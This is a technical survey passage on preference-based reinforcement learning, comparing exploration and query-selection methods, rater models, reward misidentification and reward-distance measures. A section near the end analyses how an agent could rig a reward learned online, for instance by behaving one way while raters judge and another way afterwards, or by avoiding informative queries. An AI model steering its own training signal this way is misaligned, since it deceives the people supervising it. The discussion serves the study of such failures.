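A single agent's clips tend to become more alike as it learns. Driss and colleagues address this in PB² by training three agents at once, which share a reward model but have their own policies and replay buffers. All three begin with state-entropy pretraining. The program then compares recent clips from different agents, ten pairs per session on the locomotion tasks.

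One agent, the anchor, maximizes the learned reward alone. The other two can also earn a bonus for being recognisable. A neural network called a discriminator looks at a state and predicts which agent produced it. The bonus for agent i is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right agent:

$$r_i(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \lambda \,\mathbb{1}[R_i \ge \alpha R_{\text{ref}}] \log q(i \mid s)$$

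With three indistinguishable agents, q is one third and its logarithm is −1.10. If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the right agent, the logarithm rises to −0.11. The program normalises and clips the logarithm before using it. For locomotion, λ is 0.25. The indicator in the formula applies the bonus only if the agent's predicted return, R_i, is at least 90% of the anchor's. If the anchor's predicted return is 500, an agent needs at least 450 to get the bonus.

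New answers change the reward model, so after each session the program copies the anchor's networks to the other agents and suspends the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps. The agents adapt to the new reward and then diverge again. On the Walker, three or four agents worked best. With two agents, the clips were too similar, and five agents spread the ten queries too thinly.

To imitate human inconsistency, Driss and colleagues use a scripted rater that guesses whenever

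$$|R_1 - R_2| < \varepsilon \max(R_1, R_2)$$

With ε = 0.1, the simulated rater guesses between totals of 20 and 18.5 because they differ by less than 2. With ε = 0.05, it answers correctly. This rater is described as B-Pref's Equal rater, but B-Pref's declares a tie instead of guessing, so this version is a harsher test.

On the Walker's walking task, with 100 queries and ten runs, PB² reached a return of about 750 at ε = 0.1, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. It also did better on the Quadruped. With a perfect rater, PB² and QPA performed similarly. This suggests that PB² helped mainly by producing pairs that the scripted rater could tell apart, though the scores are only indirect evidence.

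A second set of tests used very few queries. In 2D navigation, the score is a sum of negative distances to the goal, so values nearer zero are better. In the maze, higher scores are better. The results are means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
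| Maze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

In navigation, PB² did best with four queries, but QPA overtook it with ten. In the maze, PB² came last with eight queries and first with twenty. In one maze run, PB² and QPA both began with a reward model that favoured the wrong corner. QPA was still stuck there after twenty queries. One of the three PB² agents found a better route by the twelfth query. Comparisons with the other agents' routes corrected the shared reward model, and all three agents followed the better route by the sixteenth query.

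The 90% rule partly conflicts with the aim of making comparisons easy. If the reward model is accurate, agents with similar predicted returns also have similar true returns, and a rater with ε = 0.1 may have to guess between them. PB² should help most while the reward model is still wrong about some behaviours, because clips with similar predictions can then have clearly different true rewards. The rule also depends on the arbitrary level of the learned reward. If the anchor's predicted return is −100, another agent must beat the anchor, with a return of at least −90, to earn any bonus.

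The discriminator takes the numerical state as input, so it may distinguish an agent by a joint speed that no rater would see. It therefore doesn't measure what people notice. All the raters in these experiments were scripts rather than people.

### Choosing clearer pairs

PB² changes the agents so that their clips differ. Other methods look for clear pairs among the clips they already have. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues multiply uncertainty by the estimated difference in performance between the skills behind the two clips:

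$$I = (1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|)\,(1 + \text{disagreement})$$

Disagreement and skill difference both lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling. A pair with a disagreement of 1 and a skill difference of 0.1 scores 2.2. A pair with a disagreement of 0.5 and a skill difference of 0.8 scores 2.7, so the program ranks it higher even though the reward models disagree less about it.

Their simulated rater guesses when the two full trajectories have similar returns. On the Walker's running task, the rater could distinguish only 24% of pairs selected by disagreement, compared with 46% under skill-based selection. If the other answers are random guesses, the expected share of correct answers rises from 62% to 73%. The gains were much smaller on the Quadruped, from 36% to 38% of pairs for walking and from 25% to 29% for running. Skill-based selection also depends on the reward model, which estimates each skill's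 performance. If the model wrongly gives a stumble and a stride similar scores, the pair gets lower priority even though a person could rank it immediately.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rater's inability to choose as training data. The method works on a fixed dataset and trains an encoder that places two clips far apart if the rater could rank them and close together if the rater couldn't. A second training objective places preferred clips near other preferred clips and rejected clips near other rejected clips, which stops the encoder from mapping all ambiguous clips to a single point.

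The program then estimates how often raters could answer at each distance and accepts more pairs from distances where they could answer more often. Suppose raters can rank 30% of pairs at a short distance and 80% at a long one, and the two distances are equally common. Under the paper's formula, about 95% of the accepted pairs would come from the longer distance, and the share of answerable pairs would rise from 55% to 78%. The program still picks the accepted pairs with the most disagreement.

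Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with five other methods on nine tasks at two skip rates, with six runs each. CLARIFY had the highest average in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though the margins varied widely. It succeeded 29% of the time at closing a box, against 8% for the next best method, but on the Walker task it scored 796 against 789.

CLARIFY's measure of difference comes from the rater, unlike the Euclidean distance in PEBBLE's pretraining. But its encoder may misplace an exploring agent's movements if they are unlike any in its training data. Preferring clear pairs is also a drawback late in training, when an agent may need to learn small improvements that raters find hard to see.

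### How little comes from people

Lee and colleagues served as the human raters when they tested PEBBLE. They watched one-second clips and spent no more than an hour on any experiment. They taught the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to backflip with 50 queries, a cart to swing a pole with 50, and the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. They could also deliberately teach variations, such as waving a different leg.

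Those results show that informed people can teach a new behaviour quickly. But the authors knew what the algorithm needed and which movement they wanted, and they did not use human raters to compare agents with and without pretraining.

Mu and colleagues measured human accuracy by having people watch two videos and choose the one that better met an instruction, such as making the Cheetah run as fast as possible. The closer the two videos' true returns, the less often people agreed with the true reward. In a second experiment, people answered 20 queries in each of three runs for S-EPOA and three other methods. They agreed with the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries. But S-EPOA differs from those methods in both pretraining and query selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from exploration.

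CLARIFY's queries were also easier to distinguish in its human experiments, but the method chooses them from a fixed dataset and doesn't explore. Christiano and colleagues hired outside contractors, but their agents used neither entropy pretraining nor a disagreement bonus. None of these experiments gave independent raters clips from agents that differed only in how they explored.

Such a study wouldn't need a long training run. Several people could judge equal numbers of early clip pairs from a random policy, an entropy-trained policy and a skill-trained policy, with the option to say that they can't tell. How often they choose that option and how often they agree would show which clips people can judge. Measuring agreement doesn't require a true reward, so the same test would work for behaviours without one, such as a backflip.

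### Judging a clip by its decisions

Every scripted rater so far judges clips by their true rewards, and most simply add them up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider whether the agent is making good decisions. They measure this by regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour from its starting state. When actions have predictable results,

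$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr)$$

V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent could still earn from state s. Where actions have random results, the measure instead adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, so a bad decision still counts as bad when its outcome is lucky.

Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal and loses one point per step. Two clips show different ways of spending the next two steps:

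| Clip | Summed reward | Steps still needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| One step away and one step back | −2 | 4 | 2 |

A rater who adds up rewards has no preference between the clips. If the rater compares regret instead, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance of preferring the direct route, because the wandering robot has used two steps without getting any nearer the goal.

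Knox and colleagues compared the regret and summed-reward models using 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid for rewards in dollars. The average prediction loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice each person made, so regret predicted better but still left much unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment that led to a more promising state.

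The study had favourable conditions. Participants knew the true rewards, and the researchers excluded data from people who misunderstood the task, along with every "can't tell" answer. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where raters lack expertise. For example, a rater may not know whether an odd kick by the Quadruped is the start of rolling over or just another kick.

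The two ways of judging may differ most on exploratory clips. Suppose one Quadruped rolls from its back onto its feet and another lies still. Neither walks during its clip, so both total rewards are close to zero. B-Pref's Equal rater may return a tie and its Skip rater may reject the query, but a person may immediately prefer the robot that got up. Some of the human "errors" that Mu and colleagues counted on clips with similar returns could be judgements about where the movement was leading.

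## How the behaviour shown shapes the learned reward

A lopsided choice of clips needn't harm a reward model the way interviewing only city dwellers can skew a national opinion poll, because the model predicts the rater's answer to each pair of clips rather than estimating an average over clips. A model that predicts every pair correctly stays correct even if the rater sees many falls and few strides.

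### When selection changes only the speed of learning

This argument depends on three conditions:

- The preference model is correct. Some reward that the network can represent gives the rater's true choice probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The pairs vary enough to distinguish that reward from its competitors.
- The program chooses each pair without knowing how the rater will answer it.

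Write xᵢ for the i-th pair, yᵢ for the rater's answer and r for a candidate reward. The probability of the whole record is

$$P(\text{record} \mid r) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{earlier pairs and answers}) \; P(y_i \mid x_i, r)$$

The factor for xᵢ describes how the agent and the program produced the pair. It can depend on earlier answers, for example when RUNE's bonus draws the robot towards a movement or when the program ranks pairs by disagreement. But given those answers, it doesn't depend on r, so it multiplies the probability of every candidate reward by the same number and doesn't change their relative probabilities.

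In the long run, no mixture of pairs can make another reward fit better than the true one. For a single pair, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the rater's true probability, and the true reward gives that probability for every pair.

Selection does change how precisely the model learns. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two clips' feature totals and pᵢ the probability that the rater prefers the first clip. The information in the answers about the weights is

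$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

The inverse of this matrix approximates the variance of the estimated weights. Each answer adds information only about the direction in which its two clips differ. If all three conditions held, exploration would save the rater's time without changing what the model ends up learning.

### Two features that rise together

Suppose a rater likes speed and dislikes height, with true weights of 2 and −1. The robot moves by hopping, so faster clips are also higher. In every query, the first clip has one more unit of speed and one more unit of height than the second. The true rewards differ by 2 − 1 = 1, and the answers reveal only this sum. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, so they predict the same choices:

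| Difference in speed and height | Chance of choosing the first clip, true weights (2, −1) | Same chance, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| (1, −1) | 95% | 50% |

Even a million more comparisons of the first kind wouldn't distinguish the two rewards. An agent trained on the wrong one gains 0.5 for each extra unit of height, while the rater's true reward falls by 1. A few comparisons of a fast, low clip with a slow, high one would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. If the rater chooses the fast, low clip all five times in five comparisons, those answers are about 25 times as likely under the true weights as under the wrong ones.

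The two features needn't be independent for the model to eventually find the right weights, but learning may be slow. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1.1, 0.9) and half by (0.9, 1.1). To estimate the difference between the two weights as precisely as it would with pairs that differ by (1, −1), the model needs about 24 times as many answers. With a budget of a few hundred queries, it can be hard to tell whether the model is learning slowly or not at all.

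State-entropy pretraining can help here. The joint entropy of the two features is

$$H(\text{speed}, \text{height}) = H(\text{speed}) + H(\text{height}) - I(\text{speed}; \text{height})$$

The joint entropy of speed and height is the sum of their individual entropies minus their mutual information, which is large when one feature predicts the other. An agent can therefore increase its state entropy by making speed and height less predictive of each other, even if neither becomes more varied on its own. This means PEBBLE's pretraining can change the learned reward as well as speed up learning. The benefit may be small if other coordinates dominate the distance between states, or if the combinations of speed and height average out over a clip.

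RUNE's exploration bonus may be small even where the learned reward is wrong. When every pair differs by (1, 1) in speed and height, each training step changes both weights of a linear model by the same amount, so the gap between the weights stays at its random starting value. Suppose the speed weight should exceed the height weight by 3, but three models start with gaps of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. For one more unit of speed and one less of height, they predict reward changes of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, while the true change is 3. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.08, so the bonus does little to encourage a fast, low gait. The predictions would differ more if the models' starting weights were more widely scattered.

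Several reward functions can fit the same answers, so Liang and colleagues bounded each prediction between −1 and 1. The bound limits the size of the learned rewards but doesn't determine whether height should raise or lower the robot's reward.

Hu and colleagues give a real example of a single comparison that can separate two features. In one clip, a simulated Cheetah stands still, and in the other it reclines while drifting forwards. The benchmark's scripted rater scores only forward speed, so it picks the reclining Cheetah. People who want the robot to run typically would not. On ordinary running clips, the person and the script could agree almost every time. Agents trained on the script's answers often moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while those trained on human answers moved more naturally.

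### A reward model that is too simple

Now suppose the true reward rises one-for-one with speed up to a speed of 1 and is flat above that, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. It learns a slope of 1 from slow clips and a slope of 0 from fast clips. Each line predicts the kind of clip it was trained on perfectly but is wrong about the other kind.

With a mixture, the best-fitting line depends on the proportions. Suppose some queries compare speeds of 0 and 1, where the rater prefers the faster clip 73% of the time, and the rest compare speeds of 1 and 2, where the rater has no preference:

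| Share of slow pairs | Slope learned from unlimited answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.23 |
| 0% | 0.00 |

More answers make the slope more precise but don't bring it closer to the true curve. The choice of clips has changed the final reward, even though the rater answered every query honestly.

The effect on the agent depends on its starting speed. A slope of 0 gives a slow robot no reason to speed up. A slope of 1 rewards it correctly for speeding up, but would keep rewarding extra speed long after the rater had stopped caring. The benchmark's true reward for the Cheetah also levels off. According to Hu and colleagues, it rises in proportion to forward speed up to 10 metres per second.

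A neural network can represent the bend, but it needs clips from both sides to learn it. PEBBLE's reward model uses leaky ReLU units, each of which has a graph of two straight lines that meet at a bend, followed by a function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. Far beyond its training data, such a network tends to continue in a straight line until the output limit flattens it. A larger network can therefore fix an overly simple model, but it can't make up for missing clips.

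The assumption about how people choose can also be wrong. Knox and colleagues argue that raters judge by regret. If so, a model that explains their choices by summed true reward is misspecified, however large the network is.

### Throwing away answers

The remaining condition fails when the rater or the program drops a query because of its answer. Suppose a rater prefers an ordinary gait to an odd one 70% of the time, but skips half of the queries where they would choose the odd one because they feel unsure. Out of 100 comparisons, the record contains 70 choices of the ordinary gait and 15 of the odd one. The model learns that the ordinary gait is preferred 82% of the time, and the difference between the two gaits' total rewards grows from 0.85 to 1.54.

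PEBBLE and RUNE choose their pairs before the rater answers, so neither causes this distortion. The error filter in RIME can, because it drops or reverses surprising answers. If such an answer is an honest judgement about an unfamiliar movement, the filter prevents it from correcting the model's error.

Skipping a pair because it is hard to judge is less harmful. The model loses information about that pair, but the remaining answers don't bias it if the decision to skip doesn't depend on which clip the rater would have chosen. In Hu and colleagues' human experiment, people could skip pairs without using any of the feedback budget.

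### Rewards learned only from early clips

Christiano and colleagues tested drawing all the queries from the start of training. They used scripted raters, with 700 answers per run on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. The resulting rewards led to poor performance and sometimes to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

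Christiano and colleagues explain that the states an agent visits change during training, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a beginner probably loses many points and wins few. Comparisons of its clips would then often show that keeping the ball in play is better than losing a point, but rarely show the value of scoring. If the learned reward reflects only the penalty for losing points, an endless rally is a sensible response.

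Human error can't explain this result, because scripts answered the queries. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary clips or was too limited to combine early and late behaviour. Using the same number of early queries on a deliberately varied set of clips would help distinguish between these explanations.

In their main method, Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate of queries roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so they made about as many queries between one and two million steps as between two and four million. The reward model therefore got plenty of answers early in training and still got some about later behaviour.

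Real raters can disrupt such a schedule. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, since a burst of answers can concentrate on a narrow range of states.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can predict new comparisons accurately and still train a bad agent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms on three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch.

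The researchers generated clips by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, and a script compared them using the true reward. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons with all the necessary information in their inputs. The researchers then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward. These are averages over three runs:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
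|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing agents an average score of 45.0 and the successful ones only 3.4. The failing agents had learned to score well on their reward, so the reinforcement learning algorithm wasn't to blame for their failure.

In the feeding task, most clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward should have increased as the spoon got closer to the mouth, but the model learned to use the signed difference in position, which continues past zero when the spoon passes the mouth. The agent therefore earned more by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This error closely resembles the straight line fitted to slow clips, except that here the true reward falls after the mouth instead of becoming flat.

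In the reaching task, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked clips of a folded arm below clips of an arm touching the target, but it gave a high reward to folding combined with spinning. Joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward in this task, and removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the agents. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was not strongly related to how well the trained agent performed.

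*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion, in which the model relies on a pattern that correlates with the right answer in its training data but doesn't cause it. More varied clips can break that correlation. A clip with the spoon behind the head would let the rater reject that position directly.

Tien and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of answers, so nobody judged the spinning arm after it appeared. They recommend better data coverage and repeated queries. In PEBBLE, clips of the spinning arm would enter the buffer and could reach the rater in the next session. Once the feedback budget runs out, the rater can no longer correct the reward, and the agent keeps training on a fixed one, as Tien and colleagues' agent did.

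### Why a small average error isn't enough

A reward model with a low average error can still make a mistake that an agent later exploits. Suppose the model overestimates the reward by 1 for each step of a movement that makes up 0.1% of its test data, and is exact on everything else. Its average error is only 0.001, but an agent that learns to repeat that movement for 1,000 steps collects 1,000 more points of reward than the rater intended.

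Write D(s, a) for the share of test data at a given state and action, and ε for the average absolute error. The error at that state and action can't be larger than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{D(s,a)}$$

If the average error is 0.001, the error can be as high as 1 on a movement that fills 0.1% of the data, but only 0.01 on one that fills 10%. A low average error is therefore more reassuring when coverage is broader, because fewer movements are rare enough for a large error to go unnoticed. But no robot can give each of its possible states a substantial share of the data, so covering everything isn't realistic for a body like the Quadruped's.

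Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, meaning that the agent loses little reward compared with the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but Tien and colleagues' experiments with robot arms show that it does happen in practice, at least with fixed data.

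### A different reward can still be useful

A learned reward can also differ from the true one without hurting the agent's performance. In Hu and colleagues' navigation task, the true reward at each step was the negative distance to the goal. The reward learned from recent clips penalised detours more heavily and still guided the agent well. When raters kept answering throughout training, QPA often learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, and it also reached a higher score on the Quadruped running task.

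Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar. With 1,400 scripted answers, their agents did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the racing game Enduro, human raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the agent learn to pass them, something it rarely did by chance.

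There is a precise way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Let the potential be minus the number of steps remaining, and ignore discounting. From four steps away, the shaped reward is −1 − 3 + 4 = 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 − 5 + 4 = −2 for a step away. The original reward was −1 for both steps. Shaping immediately gives the better step a higher reward, but the shortest route is still best.

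These shaped rewards equal the negative regrets of the two steps. So if a rater judges by regret and actions have predictable results, a model that adds up rewards can fit the rater's answers with a shaped version of the true reward. The model would be wrong about how the rater judges, but the best policy under its reward would still be correct. This doesn't explain QPA's result, because the scripted rater in that experiment added up true rewards.

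### Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

Because useful rewards can differ in shape, scale and level, comparing them number by number would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure called EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, which ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

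The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution. This step removes the effect of any potential, so two rewards that differ only by shaping get the same standard form up to a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of test transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

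The distance is 0 when the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Constant shifts and positive rescaling don't change the correlation, as *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) points out, so the arbitrary level of a learned reward doesn't affect the distance.

The choice of test transitions does matter. For rewards that depend only on the state, EPIC comes down to their correlation across the test states. Applied to the two constructed examples, it gives very different distances for the same rewards:

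| Rewards compared | Test states | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) | Speed and height always equal | 0 |
| Weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) | Speed and height independent, with equal variance | 0.58 |
| Flat above speed 1, and a straight line | Speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Flat above speed 1, and a straight line | Speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.23 |

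The EPIC distance can be zero for a reward with the wrong sign on height if the test states have the same gaps as the training clips. *STARC* (2023) shows why by rewriting EPIC as a function of the angle between two rewards, with each transition weighted by the square root of its probability in the test distribution. A transition that never occurs has a weight of zero, so an error there adds nothing to the distance. *STARC* also notes that the original EPIC paper leaves somewhat ambiguous whether this distribution has to match the one used for the standard form.

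*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that EPIC is robust to the choice of test states. In a maze, EPIC distances were similar whether the states came from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two, and they predicted how well agents would do after training. The constructed examples show that this robustness, which was found for particular rewards and mazes, is not guaranteed in general.

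### Did RUNE learn a better reward?

Liang and colleagues used EPIC to measure how close the rewards learned by RUNE and PEBBLE were to the true reward. Over five runs on Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true one and approached it faster. Their appendix adds similar measurements on other tasks. These measurements are the most direct evidence in either paper that exploration changes the learned reward, since success rates also depend on how well the agent trains.

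Liang and colleagues took the test states from a random policy to get "uniform and wide coverage". But in PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues had justified pretraining by saying that a random policy "does not provide good state coverage". Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both papers.

A set of states can be adequate for a rough measurement but poor for teaching a task, so the two statements may concern different needs. A robot arm that moves at random will seldom grasp a handle and pull a door open. RUNE's advantage may therefore hold mainly for aimless movements near a closed door. The comparison is fair in that it used the same kind of test for both methods, but it gives little evidence about the states that matter most for success.

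A stronger test would measure the distance separately on states from a random policy, each trained agent and an expert that opens the door. If RUNE's distance were smaller on all three, its exploration would have improved the learned reward broadly. If it were smaller only on random states, the higher success rates would need another explanation.

EPIC also can't test Lee and colleagues' claim that varied clips produce a better-shaped reward, because it is designed to ignore shaping. To test it, researchers could freeze the reward models learned with and without pretraining, train new agents on each from the same random start and compare how quickly they learn. Using new agents would remove the head start that pretraining gives the original ones.

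### How an early mistake can last

The reward model affects which clips it learns from next, because the agent repeats whatever scores well. New human judgements therefore refine the model mostly on behaviour the agent already shows.

Suppose the Quadruped can crawl or trot, and a trotting clip is worth 2 more points than a crawling one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater still chooses the crawl 12% of the time. If one such answer makes the agent stop trotting, and old clips soon leave the query buffer, all later comparisons are between crawls. More answers then can't correct the mistake, and about 12% of runs keep it. If exploration produces enough trotting for three comparisons between a trot and a crawl, and the reward model follows the majority, the figure drops to 4%.

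The loop in this example does harm by ending the variety that correct learning depends on, even though the later answers are correct and the program has kept them all. Relabelling the buffer doesn't help, because it applies the same mistaken reward to old trots.

In a single maze run by Driss and colleagues, QPA's agent got stuck in this way after a bad early reward, while PB² escaped because one of its agents supplied a different route to compare.

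On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first comparisons before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that an untrained model would lead the agent irreversibly to a bad policy. The extra training makes better use of the first comparisons but can't supply behaviour missing from the first clips.

The loop often helps because it brings overvalued movements back to the rater for correction, and because early success leads to more clips of competent movement.

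### Selecting evidence or steering the result

An agent whose behaviour affects its future reward could in principle learn to manipulate that reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this danger for agents that learn a reward while maximizing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives a reward of 1, so the child would benefit from hearing "banker".

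| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent can do | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Nothing, because asking only reveals a settled fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each independently gives either answer with equal chance | Change the answer, but not the average result | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decide the goal | Riggable |

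A learning process is unriggable if the expected learned reward is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward, so the agent can only discover it.

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that always plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. The coin also determines which side's victory the player is rewarded for, normally its own. Before the toss, the player can reverse this second rule so that it is rewarded for losing. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the average reward function doesn't change, but the player benefits because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

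An ideal learner of human preferences would be uninfluenceable, provided that the rater's judgement is fixed and the preference model is right. The robot's behaviour would affect how much the learner finds out, but wouldn't push it towards any particular conclusion. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to the weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), so its average estimate is (1.25, −0.25). If the robot only hops, every pair differs by (1, 1) and the estimate stays the same. If the robot also tries fast, low movements, the rater's answers identify one set of weights or the other, but the average of the two possible estimates is still (1.25, −0.25).

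PEBBLE and RUNE instead use fitted networks, which behave differently. A linear model whose weights start near zero and that is trained only on hopping learns weights of about (0.5, 0.5), whichever weights are true. If it is trained on both kinds of pair, it learns the true weights, which average (1.25, −0.25). The expected learned reward therefore depends on the robot's behaviour, so the process is riggable under Armstrong and colleagues' definition. The straight-line model of speed is also riggable, because slow clips give it a slope of 1 and fast clips give it a slope of 0.

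A riggable process leads to manipulation only if the agent also has a reason to exploit it. An agent that planned ahead could run slowly while the rater was answering, so that the model learned a slope of 1, and then run very fast to collect the reward. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn and chooses its policy accordingly.

PEBBLE's training gives its agent no such incentive. During pretraining, the agent maximizes state entropy, which doesn't depend on what the rater will later prefer. Afterwards, SAC trains it on the current reward model as though that reward were permanent. The critic doesn't estimate how a movement might change the next version of the reward, so the agent can't gain by choosing clips that would make the reward easier to earn.

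RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting places where the rater's answers would be informative, but the bonus doesn't favour any particular answer. It depends on the spread of the reward models' predictions, which would stay the same if every prediction changed sign. An agent that planned ahead would have a perverse incentive to keep the rater from judging movements the models disagree about, since answers would shrink the bonus. RUNE's agent, like PEBBLE's, doesn't anticipate this because it treats its present rewards as fixed.

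In both methods, the agent's exploration drive is better described as selecting evidence than as aiming at a particular reward. This selection can still bias the learned reward when the reward model is too simple or the clips are consistent with several rewards. The agent also favours movements with high predicted reward, so the model gets more evidence about those movements. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit human biases by accident, so it could settle on behaviour that raters consistently misjudge without planning to deceive them.

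The warm start in *RIME* influences the learned reward more directly, because the exploration reward then sets the reward model's starting point as well as the data it is trained on.

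## Other ways to decide what people are shown

PEBBLE's agent looks for states unlike those it has visited, and RUNE's looks for movements on which its reward models disagree. Neither method's exploration bonus rewards the agent for getting closer to behaviour that raters have liked. Other methods do, and some also synthesise the clips, plan the comparisons mathematically or let people point out where the agent should go next.

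### Returning to places raters preferred

SENIOR, which Ni and colleagues built for robot arms, rewards the agent for reaching positions that are common in preferred clips but rare in its own experience. It measures how common a position is with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every recorded position and averages the curves:

$$\hat f(p) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{p-p_i}{h}\right)$$

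Here p is the position of the robot's hand, n is the number of recorded positions, K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. The program computes one density from the answered queries and another from a sample of the replay buffer, then divides the first by the second:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\text{preferred}}(p)}{\hat f_{\text{visited}}(p)}$$

Suppose two positions both have a density of 0.2 in the preferred clips. The arm visits the first rarely, with a density of 0.02, and the second often, with a density of 0.2. The ratios are 0.2/0.02 = 10 and 0.2/0.2 = 1. A position absent from the preferred clips has a ratio of about 0, however rarely the arm visits it.

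The program rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by a weight β that starts at 0.1 and shrinks over time, and adds the result to the learned reward as a bonus. If the ratios in its sample range from 0 to 10, the bonus starts at 0.1 for the first position and 0.01 for the second.

Ni and colleagues describe the first density as a measure of what people prefer, but it comes from a dataset that holds both clips of every query, and they don't specify that the program leaves out the losing clips. If it keeps them, the bonus favours places raters have judged, whether or not they liked what they saw.

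### Picking clips that move in different directions

SENIOR also has its own rule for choosing queries. Uncertainty-based selection can pick a clip in which the arm hardly moves, and such a clip is hard to judge and teaches little about the task. SENIOR therefore scores each pair by how spread out the hand's positions are within the two clips:

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^2} \hat f_{\sigma^2}(p)}$$

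For a hand that moves along a line, with a bandwidth of 1 cm, the density at its position is about 0.40 if it stays still and about 0.02 if it sweeps evenly across 50 cm. With 50 steps per clip, a pair of motionless clips scores 0.025 and a pair of sweeping clips scores 0.5. The program keeps the 30% of pairs with the most motion.

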